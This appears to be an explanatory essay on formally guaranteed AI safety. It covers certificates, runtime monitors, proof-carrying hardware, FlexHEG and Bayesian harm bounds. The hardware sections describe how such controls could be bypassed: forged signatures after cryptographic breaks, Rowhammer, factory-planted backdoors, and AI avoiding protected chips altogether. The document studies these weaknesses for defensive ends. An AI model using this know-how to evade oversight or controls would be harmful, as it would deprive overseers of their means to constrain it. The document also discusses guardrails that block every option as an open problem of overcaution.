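For example, let x be a drone's distance in meters from its landing pad. The drone starts at most 1 meter away. It should come within 0.1 meters of the pad without first drifting 20 meters away, where there are power lines. At each step, the controller halves the distance with probability 0.6, but with probability 0.4 a gust increases it by half. The expected next distance is 0.6 × 0.5x + 0.4 × 1.5x = 0.9x.

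The simplest choice, V(x) = x, works. It is never negative and starts at 1 or less. Outside the target, it falls by 0.1x on average, which is at least 0.01. In the unsafe states, V is at least 20, which equals 1/(1 − 0.95), so the drone succeeds with probability at least 95%.

The proof can be explained with gamblers who each start with at most 1 dollar, cannot go into debt, play games that lose money on average, and stop if they reach 20 dollars. If more than one in twenty reached 20 dollars, the average holding would exceed 1 dollar, which is impossible when every game loses money on average. V behaves like a gambler's holding, so it reaches 20 in at most 5% of runs. The remaining runs must eventually reach the target, because V cannot go below zero and so cannot keep falling by at least ε on average forever. The bound holds for any number of steps, unlike the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound on model error,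 which gets worse with every step.

A better certificate can improve the bound without changing the drone. If V(x) = x^1.5, the expected next value is about 0.947 times the current one, so V still falls. V is now at least 89.4 in the unsafe states, which raises the guaranteed probability to 98.9%. A low bound may therefore mean only that nobody has found a good certificate. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) obtained an exponentially tighter bound for such certificates by analyzing the factor by which V falls instead of the amount.

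The tighter bound tolerates less uncertainty about the wind. With V(x) = x, the score falls on average as long as the probability of a gust is below 0.5. With V(x) = x^1.5, it does so only up to about 0.43. If meteorologists can only place the probability between 0.3 and 0.45, the first certificate still proves 95%, but the second proves nothing because it doesn't cover the whole range.

### The systems that researchers can certify

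The drone's certificate is simple enough to check by hand. For a realistic controller, V is usually a neural network, and a program has to verify that the conditions hold at infinitely many states. One method divides the state space into small cells and computes bounds on V that hold throughout each cell. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells, five give 10 billion, and ten give 10²⁰.

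*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into training. The training loss measures how far V could violate the conditions in each cell, so a loss of zero proves that V meets them everywhere. To save computation, the method splits only the most troublesome cells and merges others. It can also train the controller and the certificate together, so that a violated condition leads to a change in the controller. With a required success probability of 0.95, the method worked for systems with up to five state variables, while the closest earlier work on continuous-time systems had stopped at two.

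For larger systems, Kong and colleagues checked the conditions at random samples, which worked for at least ten variables. This gives a statistical result that, with high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a region the sampling would rarely hit. Because the conditions may fail in that region and the theorem needs them to hold at every relevant state, the result is not a sound bound on the risk. Even a tiny region may still matter if the controller tends to steer the system into it.

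These systems are small compared with the ones ARIA had in mind. Going from two variables to five is real progress, but a power grid has thousands. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), a survey of such methods, reports an acute need for solutions that scale. ARIA's 2026 thesis acknowledges that a closed-form proof of stability for a neural network controlling a power grid may be intractable, and presents learned certificates as the promising alternative.

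### Monitors and backup controllers

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by checking the system while it runs, most simply with a runtime monitor. If the tank's model allows inflows of up to 8 and a sensor reports 9, the model is wrong, but the tank still has more than 40 cubic meters to spare, so the monitor has time to hand control to a more cautious policy. In the version where larger inflows are merely improbable, the first unexpected inflow may overflow the tank.

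A monitor can also use certificates to check the model. If a danger score should fall on average but keeps rising, that is evidence against the model. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is about this kind of monitoring.

A simplex architecture pairs an advanced controller with a cautious backup. In the traditional version, the backup is proven safe, and a decision module switches to it before the advanced controller can bring the system to a state from which the backup could not keep it safe. The module has to switch before the system is unsafe because a moving vehicle, for example, needs time to stop.

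*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the backup controller does not need to be verified. At every step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the backup adds a sequence of commands that should bring the system to safety. The decision module checks the combined sequence against a model of the system. If every state is acceptable and the last command can safely continue forever, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. If the check fails or takes too long, the module continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

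The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe stored sequence, and the module replaces it only with another safe one, so a safe sequence is always available, however badly either controller behaves.

In one experiment, simulated F-16s flew toward each other across a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When three aircraft relied on these networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other. Adding a decision module that enforced a minimum separation of 1,500 feet kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart. In a test of the module with fifteen aircraft and 240 state variables, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet.

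The half-foot margin is less impressive than it looks. The module checked each sequence by simulating a single future, without wind or sensor error, and the test then took place in the same simulation. In a separate test with seven simple robots, Mehmood and colleagues did allow for uncertainty and computed every position that the robots might reach, which took about two milliseconds. Across these results, the guarantee weakens as the systems get larger or more complicated:

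| Work | State variables | Guarantee in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, full check | Up to 5 | Success probability of at least 0.95 |
| Kong and colleagues, random samples | At least 10 | Conditions hold outside a small unchecked region |
| Mehmood and colleagues, robots | 28, with simple linear motion | Safety for every disturbance within stated limits |
| Mehmood and colleagues, aircraft | 240 | Safety in one simulated future |

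Simplex designs also need a safe state to fall back on. A car can pull over, a drone can land, and aircraft can fly in separate circles until people intervene. A power grid has no equivalent; the closest option is to cut off some customers, and the specification would have to accept the resulting harm. Even so, the design remains a standard way to handle the limits of verification. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as the runtime layer because complete verification of realistic systems with learned components is not yet feasible.

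### Dickson's objection

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson also argues that guarantees about a model cannot become strong guarantees about the world, because proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical systems. His main example is the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself or the effects of a transistor failure. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software.

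He adds that a physical model needs accurate data about the starting state, which are often harder to get than the model. He also argues that if proofs that a drone cannot crash were practical, companies would already have them, because they would be worth a great deal of money even if nobody worried about AI.

Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a sound over-approximation does not need complete starting data. The proof about the tank requires only that the level be at most 58, so it holds whether the true level is 31 or 47. She also argues that engineers often need to model only one level of detail. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot was good enough to beat most people.

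The robot is a weak example for her purpose, and she acknowledges that its model's error has no certified limit. A robot can win at table tennis with a model that is right most of the time, but a guarantee requires a model that includes everything that can happen. She responds to the argument from absence by saying that she expects AI to make formal modeling take much less work, which would explain why few such proofs exist today. She grants that people can reasonably disagree about how soon this will happen.

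In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro argued that physicists already have a complete formal account of everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. Another commenter replied that deriving the behavior of water or semiconductors from fundamental physics depends on local approximations and measurements, and that engineers overbuild to suppress effects they have no good theory of.

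Overbuilding is a kind of over-approximation, so this partly supports Ammann. Engineers obtain reliable limits without deriving them from physics. But an over-approximation protects only against unknown values of things the model includes. The range from 0 to 8 covers every possible flow through the tank's pipe, but not a burst water main that floods the tank from above, unless somebody thought to include it. Ammann's remedies are human review, AI assistants that look for surprising consequences of the model, and runtime monitors. These can find omissions but cannot show that none remain.

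Probabilities are no easier to establish. The operator would need about 340 flood-free years in an unchanging climate to confirm the one-in-a-million limit, by the same calculation as for the autonomous car's test miles.

The exchange also leaves open what happens when a powerful optimizer exploits errors in the model. Suppose a grid model overstates how much current one line can carry. The error could stay harmless for years if human operators never load that line heavily. An AI system that searches millions of policies for the cheapest will favor those that use the capacity that doesn't exist, and each will come with a valid proof that it is safe in the model. A search that rewards policies for scoring well in the model is enough to cause this, even without deception. Engineers' safety margins reflect experience with how people have run such systems. A controller that outperforms people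 will probably run the system differently, so those margins may not be enough.

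## Proof-carrying code enforced by hardware

The hardware camp assumes that an adversary is searching every model and every machine for errors, and that it searches better than people do. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) plan for an AI that is hostile or serves someone hostile. They want dangerous machines of every kind to carry out only actions that come with a proof that they follow the rules. This requirement would apply first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make those chips.

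### The parts of the design

Their general term is *provably compliant system*, which covers any combination of hardware, software and social institutions that provably meets a formal specification. The main parts are:

- *Proof-carrying code* is software that arrives with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification.
- A *provable contract* is a rule that secure hardware checks before a physical action takes place. It extends the "smart contract" of blockchains, which carries out a transaction only when stated conditions hold.
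- *Provably compliant hardware* is a device that acts only as its provable contract allows. A compliant graphics processor, for instance, would run nothing but suitable proof-carrying code.
- A *provable meta-contract* limits how people may create or change other contracts, for example by fixing a voting procedure. At the highest level, one might encode basic human values.

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis, is the oldest of these ideas. The receiving machine itself computes the conditions a program must meet to be safe, and the sender must supply a proof that the program meets them.

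Suppose a program copies a message of n bytes into a 64-byte region of memory and must never write outside that region. The program first checks that n is at most 64, and stops if it isn't. It then writes to positions i = 0, 1, …, n − 1. The receiving machine derives a condition from this code: if n ≤ 64 and 0 ≤ i < n, then 0 ≤ i < 64. The proof takes one step, because i < n and n ≤ 64 give i < 64.

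If someone deletes the length check while the program is in transit, the machine derives a different condition, which no longer contains n ≤ 64. That condition is false for n = 100 and i = 80, so no valid proof of it exists and the machine rejects the program. The machine doesn't need information about who sent the program or whether anyone altered it.

Early uses covered simple properties of this kind. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs too complex for people, which would let hardware demand much richer properties. They also make a prediction they call controversial, that powerful proof-carrying code will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of networks are too messy to verify. Instead, an AI would discover an algorithm by training a network, and that AI or another would rewrite the algorithm as ordinary code.

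An early reviewer pointed out that compliant hardware should refuse to train a network, because training means running the network before anyone has proved anything about it. The reviewer suggested instead proving that no information about the network can leave the training run except to the process that checks its safety, though this would also be hard to prove.

### One request, from arrival to refusal

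Suppose a company wants to run a program on a protected chip in a data center. A contract allows the program to send data only to approved addresses and requires it to stop by a fixed date.

1. The company's AI writes the program and a proof that it satisfies the contract. Nobody at the data center has to trust the AI or understand the proof.
2. The chip confirms that it holds the current contract. A change to the contract counts only if it satisfies the meta-contract, for instance because enough members of a named committee signed it.
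3. The checker goes through the proof line by line. The last line must be a statement about this exact program and this exact contract, or else a sender could attach a proof about a harmless program to a harmful one.
4. If every line is valid, the chip runs the program. It can store the result, so that it checks each program only once.
5. If any line is invalid, the chip refuses, even if the program is in fact harmless.

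An attacker might try to bypass the checker by drilling into the device, so it carries sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, electromagnetic fields and the like. When the sensors detect an intrusion, the chip erases its cryptographic keys (zeroisation) and may blow internal fuses to disable itself permanently. Without its keys, it cannot decrypt its stored data or identify itself to other protected devices.

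Tegmark and Omohundro point out that someone who cannot take over the chips may still be able to destroy them by tripping the sensors on purpose. Less sensitive sensors would make this sabotage harder, but they would also miss more break-ins.

### Why intelligence is supposed not to matter

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that this design would hold against any adversary: "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". The argument behind the claim has four steps:

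1. A protected device acts only after its checker accepts a proof that the action meets the specification.
2. The checker accepts only valid proofs, and a valid proof with true assumptions has a true conclusion.
3. The assumptions, which describe the device and its surroundings, are true.
4. Every action of the device therefore meets the specification.

The argument holds regardless of who wrote the proof. This is an advantage over testing, which becomes less informative as systems get better at recognizing tests. A more intelligent AI can find more valid proofs, but it cannot find a valid proof of something that doesn't follow from the assumptions.

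However, intelligence does help an attacker look for exceptions to the premises, and the claim needs at least six of them:

| Premise | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | It never accepts an invalid proof | A bug in the checker or in the computer that runs it |
| Right specification | Meeting it rules out the harm that people want to prevent | A harmful action that the rules allow |
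| Correct physical model | The device behaves as the proof assumes | A physical effect that the model omits |
| Faithful manufacture | The device matches the design that engineers verified | A hidden circuit that someone adds at the factory |
| Secure cryptography | Nobody can forge signatures or recover keys | A mathematical discovery |
| No route around the hardware | Every dangerous action passes through a protected device | An older machine without a checker |

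The first premise is the easiest to defend, because a checker can be short enough for many people to inspect. The checker's result also depends on an operating system and a processor, which are far more complicated, but separate teams could run different checkers on different machines and compare the results.

Writing an adequate specification is harder. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. It is, but someone with a stolen password would meet that specification. They also repeat a story that, for 15 years, the code guarding American nuclear missiles against unauthorized launch was 00000000. Even if the lock had been proven to open only for the right code, that code would have been easy to guess.

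They describe a manufacturing attack that works even if the software is flawless. Someone adds a tiny capacitor to a chip's design. The capacitor charges a little each time a rarely used instruction runs, and opens a backdoor once it is full.

If each of the six premises had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 6%. Even that figure is optimistic in the setting Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind, because an intelligent attacker would concentrate on the weakest premise.

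### Rowhammer and the physical model

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof could lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". The physical model can also fail in a much more ordinary way.

Computer memory stores bits as small electric charges in tightly packed rows of cells. Reading the same rows over and over can drain charge from neighboring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker can use it to change another program's data or extract cryptographic keys.

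The proof about the copying program assumes that memory keeps its contents until an instruction overwrites them. With Rowhammer, a program can satisfy the rule "never write outside the region" and still change what is stored outside it. The proof remains valid, but the chip does not behave as the proof assumes. Ordinary electromagnetism, which the model of digital memory left out, explains the effect without any revision to fundamental physics.

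Omohundro raised Rowhammer himself in the discussion under Dickson's paper. He proposed a formal model of the electrical effect, a provable description of every access pattern that triggers it, and AI that rewrites software to avoid those patterns. Ideally, manufacturers would also build chips that provably behave like the digital model. These measures could work against Rowhammer because engineers now know about it. A proof written before its discovery would have relied on a hardware model that left it out, and today's models may omit a similar effect.

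A sound over-approximation of the hardware's behavior offers some protection against unknown effects. A model that allows any bit to flip at any time covers Rowhammer and much else, but almost no program can be proved to do anything useful under it. A model that allows one flip per 64-bit word is more practical, since error-correcting memory can repair a single flip. The guarantee then holds until an attacker causes several flips in the same word.

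### The cryptographic premise in 2026

The design relies on cryptography wherever one device has to trust another, for example when a committee signs a new contract or a chip identifies itself to a distant customer. Proofs that such methods are secure usually assume some mathematical problem is hard to solve. In the same discussion, Omohundro called the assumptions behind public-key cryptography "much dicier" than the basic assumptions, and warned that a false assumption can invalidate every guarantee that depends on it.

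On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing models it had not yet released, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical and as old as the methods themselves, so careful programming would not have prevented them.

The two companies also said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, which rely on different mathematics. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods, so the announcement does not show that anyone could take over a protected chip. Because of the findings, they are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

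The finding supports the hardware camp's worry by confirming that AI can find flaws in systems people had trusted for years. But it weakens the camp's promise that intelligence would not matter, because more capable searchers overturned the kind of assumption the design needs.

Suppose a chip accepts new contracts if they are signed, and an attacker has learned to forge the signatures. The attacker signs a contract that permits everything. The checker then correctly verifies programs against the forged contract, and every theorem about the chip still holds.

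Replacing the scheme is awkward too, because the chip has to use the old scheme to authenticate the update that retires it. The owner must therefore finish the update before attackers learn to forge the old signatures. A safer chip would require two signatures from the start, based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both.

Newer cryptography can still have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another attack on a shortened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can confirm a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. For subtler results, a machine-checked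 proof helps, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem states what was intended, so the specification premise matters even in pure mathematics.

### Does every safe system have a proof?

*Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that proofs of this kind only move the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. It favors working through the threats directly. Omohundro replied that this gets the implication backwards. He claims that a complex system *without* a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe and that powerful AI will find the flaw, not that formal verification makes safety easy.

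Tegmark and Omohundro base a stronger version of this argument on Gödel's completeness theorem (not his better-known incompleteness theorems). Let T be a set of axioms and φ a statement, both in first-order logic, the standard language of formal mathematics. If φ is true in every structure (any situation, real or imaginary) that satisfies T, the theorem guarantees that φ has a finite proof from T. So if φ has no proof from T, some structure satisfies T and violates φ.

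Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

But the structure that violates φ need not be the real world. Suppose the axioms about the stormwater tank specify only that its pipe carries at most 60 cubic meters an hour. Then no proof of safety exists, and the theorem correctly implies that the axioms allow an overflow. If the real pipe carries at most 8, that overflow never happens, and no amount of intelligence can make the pipe carry more. Even when a proof does exist, the theorem gives no reason to think that the axioms are true of a particular tank or chip, so it cannot provide a proof about a physical system.

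The argument works better for a digital machine whose rules are completely known. Gödel's theorem is not needed, because one could in principle list every state the machine can reach, and if none of them is bad, the list is a proof of safety. But the list may be impossibly long. A memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good designs have much shorter proofs, but the theorem sets no limit on length, and complexity theorists expect that some safe machines have no short proof at all.

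The step from "a violation exists" to "a powerful enemy may well find it" is also doubtful. Tegmark and Omohundro's own design uses keys, and a correct guess is always possible, so a violation exists. But each guess at a 256-bit key has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of being right, so nobody will find the violation by guessing.

A more modest version of the argument still holds. Engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify, so the existence of unverifiable programs is no objection. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* makes the same point by analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Omohundro adds that a programmer with good reason to trust a program already has an informal argument for it, and that formal versions of such arguments are typically four to ten times as long. If the programmer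 has no such argument, he thinks nobody should deploy the program where it could hurt people. This rule is sensible for software that faces skilled attackers, but because of decades of security flaws rather than Gödel's results.

### Three objections and Omohundro's replies

Dickson asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A buyer would have to confirm that every wire and transistor matches the design and that nobody added a backdoor. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require intensive and continuous physical inspection.

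Omohundro's answer is to record each component's history, from manufacture through every later repair, in a form that others can verify. A remote customer could then rely on *attestation*, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about what it is and what it is running. But the signature shows only that the signer had the key. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Intel's SGX, a protected area inside some processors, as an existing step toward their hardware. According to *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, someone extracted an important SGX key from one line of Intel processors in March 2026, reaching root keys stored in the hardware. An attacker with root keys can forge attestations. The records must also begin with a first machine that people inspect by other means, so Omohundro's answer reduces the need for inspection but doesn't remove it.

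Another commenter accepted that a program can carry a proof about its own behavior, but asked how it could carry a proof that it will not harm other systems. The commenter's example was an internet server running an old version of the database program MySQL, where a series of ordinary requests might trigger an undiscovered bug. No specification can identify and exclude those requests, and the checker does not have a copy of every system the program might contact. A rule against all outside contact would prevent such harm, but the program would then be of little use.

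Omohundro's reply to a different commenter suggests an answer. He wrote that he aims to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, which puts the burden of proof on the server's owner. The owner knows which software the server runs and can prove that no series of requests will break it. This is a better division of labor, because the sender would have to consider every system instead of just one. But it protects only verified servers, and Omohundro expects society to replace most insecure systems only after large AI-powered attacks begin. DNA synthesis is a harder case because no one can redesign the human body to be verifiable.

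The last objection is that an AI could avoid protected infrastructure altogether. One commenter imagined it building its own, hidden underground or off the planet, with machines that copy themselves. Omohundro agreed that this problem is "potentially huge". His eventual solution requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before this happens the most dangerous. He suggested networks of sensors that provably transmit nothing unless they detect a specified situation, which might let rival countries monitor each other without spying. He said he did not yet understand the dynamics very well.

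This is close to conceding the point, and the AI would not need a hidden factory. Omohundro noted in 2024 that a capable open model could already run on a $90 computer, and that the world had huge amounts of unprotected computing power. So the premise that an AI cannot avoid the hardware is false today. It could become true for the largest AI systems, which need thousands of specialized chips from a few suppliers.

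### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, target those chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview of the idea. Ammann and Dalrymple are co-authors, so leading members of the world-model camp are also working on hardware. The motive, according to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on Bengio's website, is that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure that no credible effort to get around them would succeed.

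*Part II* of a series that ARIA commissioned (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design with two main components. A *Guarantee Processor* monitors how an AI chip is used and checks that use against a set of rules. A *Secure Enclosure* protects the processor and the chip from physical tampering. The rules can change if enough of the designated parties approve, much as under a provable meta-contract. The design would be open source, so that the chip's owner can check that it contains no backdoor.

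FlexHEG would guarantee less than the 2023 design. It lets a developer show what a set of chips did, or commit to what they will do, without revealing the model's details. For example, it could limit the computation used in a training run. A single chip cannot enforce such a limit, because the developer could divide the run among thousands of chips, so the Guarantee Processors have to exchange authenticated messages and add up their counts. The total would establish how large the run was, but not that the trained model is safe.

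For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne favor placing the Guarantee Processor directly in the path of data entering and leaving the chip, for example in place of the chip's network controller. The processor can then check the work without relying on what happens inside the chip.

How much protection a chip's enclosure must provide depends on the claim. To verify past use, the enclosure only has to show signs of tampering, so that nobody can secretly alter a large number of chips. If inspectors open 300 randomly chosen chips, would recognize any alteration, and find none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the chips have been altered. In a fleet of 100,000, nearly 1,000 chips could still have been altered, which is tolerable if the danger comes from very large training runs but unacceptable if one chip can do great harm. To guarantee that future use will comply with an agreement,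 the enclosure also has to disable the chip permanently before an attacker gets in, because a developer might otherwise break the agreement openly.

Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for a major expansion of data centers. They compare several routes:

- Building the components into new AI chips gives the best security. They estimate one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop mattering for frontier AI, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in all.
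- Adding components to existing chips is faster, but an attacker can detach them more easily.
- Changing only the firmware or software is fastest, but relies on the limited security that chips already have.

The first route could not have displaced unprotected chips before 2029, even if manufacturers had started in April 2025. When the report appeared that month, it still listed the enclosure and the Guarantee Processor as future work, along with accurate records of each computation and automated checking. A prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside did exist. In *flexHEG*, a talk given that February, Dalrymple (2025) pointed to DARPA's work on software without exploitable bugs as evidence that secure systems are possible. He divided the remaining task into six smaller problems, which he described as "still not all completely solved".

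## Bayesian bounds on the probability of harm

The hardware camp's proofs depend on a correct model of the device and its surroundings. Bengio assumes that nobody knows which model of the world is correct. He wants an AI system to keep many candidate models, weight each by how well it explains the evidence, and refuse an action if any sufficiently plausible model gives that action too high a probability of harm.

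In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare bounding the probability of harm to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote could approve a harmful action if the correct member is in the minority. If the committee instead uses its members' highest estimate of harm, it cannot underestimate the danger, because one of those estimates is correct.

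### Three theories about one action

A theory here assigns a probability to everything the system might observe. Each theory starts with a *prior* weight. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. The updated weights form the *posterior*.

Suppose an AI system at a chemical plant proposes to raise a reactor's temperature, and three theories about the reaction remain:

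| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The weighted average is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0117, and more than three quarters of it comes from C. A more cautious rule uses the highest probability of harm given by any theory above a minimum weight. With a cutoff of 0.05, only A and B count, and the estimate is 0.02. Lowering the cutoff to 0.005 includes C and raises the estimate to 0.9.

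If the plant's guardrail blocks any action with an estimate above 0.025, it allows the change under the average and the first cutoff but blocks it under the second. If C also predicts disaster from cooling the reactor or shutting it down, the guardrail blocks every option the plant has under the second cutoff.

A single trial could end this deadlock, but the guardrail blocks it. If the plant raised the temperature once and nothing went wrong, C's weight would fall from 1% to about 0.1%, below the cutoff, because C gave that outcome only a 10% chance. Experience with other actions does not help wherever A and C make the same predictions. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions to the system.

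### The bound for independent data

The kind of data determines how low the cutoff has to be. In the simpler case, each observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the set of theories is finite or countable (its members could be listed), that no two theories are identical, and that the true theory is in the set with a prior weight above zero.

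A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 then implies that the true theory's weight approaches 1 as data accumulate. So after some number of observations N, the true theory always has the largest weight.

The harm bound follows in one line. Let w(τ) be the posterior weight of a theory τ and h(τ) the probability of harm it predicts. Let τ\* be the true theory, and let τ′ be the theory with the highest value of w × h, which makes it both plausible and alarming. After N observations,

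w(τ\*) h(τ′) ≥ w(τ′) h(τ′) ≥ w(τ\*) h(τ\*).

The first inequality holds because the truth has the largest weight, and the second because τ′ has the largest product. Dividing by w(τ\*) gives h(τ′) ≥ h(τ\*), so the probability of harm under τ′ is at least the true probability.

For the reactor, the products are 0.0009 for A, 0.0018 for B and 0.009 for C, so the rule picks C and returns 0.9. If the plant has already passed N observations, A is the true theory and the real probability is 0.001. The bound is correct but useless for deciding whether to heat the reactor.

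The theorem also doesn't give N. How fast a false theory loses weight depends on how much its predictions differ from the truth. Suppose the true rate at which a valve sticks is 1%. A rival theory that predicts 50% typically falls to a thousandth of the true theory's weight after about 11 uses of the valve, while one that predicts 2% takes about 2,200. Without knowing which theory is true, nobody can tell when N has been passed, so this guarantee is asymptotic.

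### The bound for everything else

Real data are rarely independent, because an AI system's own actions change the data it receives next. The second result drops the assumption of independence, and each theory assigns probabilities to whole histories of observations. The set of theories must still be countable and contain the true one.

Bengio and colleagues first prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's weight, which equals 1 plus the ratio of the rivals' total weight to the true theory's. Suppose the true theory gives rain a 50% chance and a rival gives it 80%. Rain multiplies the ratio of the rival's weight to the true theory's by 1.6, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.4. Each happens half the time, so the average factor is 1, and a false theory can gain on the true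 one by luck but not on average.

The reciprocal therefore never rises on average, so it is a supermartingale, like the drone's danger score. Its chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, by the argument about the gamblers.

The harm bound then needs only a cutoff below δ times the truth's prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the truth stays above the cutoff forever, so the worst case among the theories above it is never lower than the true probability of harm. (The set of theories in the paper is slightly larger, but for the reactor it makes no difference.)

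If A, B and C started with equal weights of 1/3, the plant's choices are:

| Cutoff | Probability that the bound always holds | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | at least 85% | 0.02 |
| 0.016 | at least 95% | 0.02 |
| 0.005 | at least 98.5% | 0.9 |

Unlike the first result, this one holds from the first observation and for all times and actions together, so the plant has to allow for δ only once. For example, if the system takes 20 actions, each with a bound of at most 0.1%, and δ is 1%, the chance that any of them causes harm is at most 3%.

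The bound is hard to use when the true theory has a low prior weight. With a million equally weighted theories, a 99% guarantee needs a cutoff below one in a hundred million, so the cautious set would include almost every theory that the evidence has not all but ruled out. A prior that favors short theories may give a complicated true theory far less weight than one in a million. The plant's operators also can't look up the true theory's prior weight without knowing which theory is true, so they have to assume a lower limit for it.

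### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine has a hidden list of the same kind. An arm's average payout is the number of places where both lists have a 1, and random noise shifts each payout. If a payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The best-paying arms are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

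The player starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible hidden lists, updates after each pull, and gets at most 25 pulls. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a threshold. Over 10,000 games per setting, the results were:

- A guardrail that knew the hidden list had almost no explosions at low thresholds but many at a threshold of 10%. Taking a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of an explosion.
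- A guardrail that used the posterior average had no explosions at low thresholds and frequent ones at higher thresholds.
- The cautious rule with a cutoff near zero blocked almost every arm, so it had few explosions and earned little. With a cutoff near 1, it blocked few arms and the machine often exploded.
- With intermediate cutoffs, the cautious rule performed much like the average, sometimes with fewer explosions and higher payouts and sometimes the reverse.
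- The rule for independent data, whose assumptions do not hold here, was about as restrictive as the cautious rule with a very low cutoff.

The cautious bound thus showed no clear advantage over a plain average. The conditions were also ideal, because the truth was always among the 1,024 theories and the computer could calculate the posterior exactly. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes such tests as toy settings. A 95% guarantee would need a cutoff below 0.00005, at which the guardrail would presumably block nearly everything.

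A further test shows that a high success rate can mislead. With high cutoffs, the estimate was at or above the true risk more often than the theorem requires, but mainly for the less dangerous arms. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, the estimate was usually too low.

### When the true theory is missing

Both bounds fail if the true theory is outside the set. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and a set that contains only two theories, one biased toward heads and the other equally biased toward tails. Suppose the biases are 70% and 30%. Each head multiplies the first theory's weight relative to the second by 7/3, and each tail divides it by the same factor. With ten more heads than tails, the first theory has about 4,800 times the weight of the second. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails usually differ by at least ten.

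The posterior will then assign more than 99.9% probability to a false theory, and later it may assign just as much to the other one. If one theory predicts that an action is safe and the other that it is harmful, the guardrail's decision depends on luck, and more data does not help.

When no theory in the set is true, the weight generally moves to the theories that predict the data best. This is somewhat reassuring if the data include many examples of the harm in question. But a theory can fit everything seen so far and still be badly wrong about a kind of harm that has never happened.

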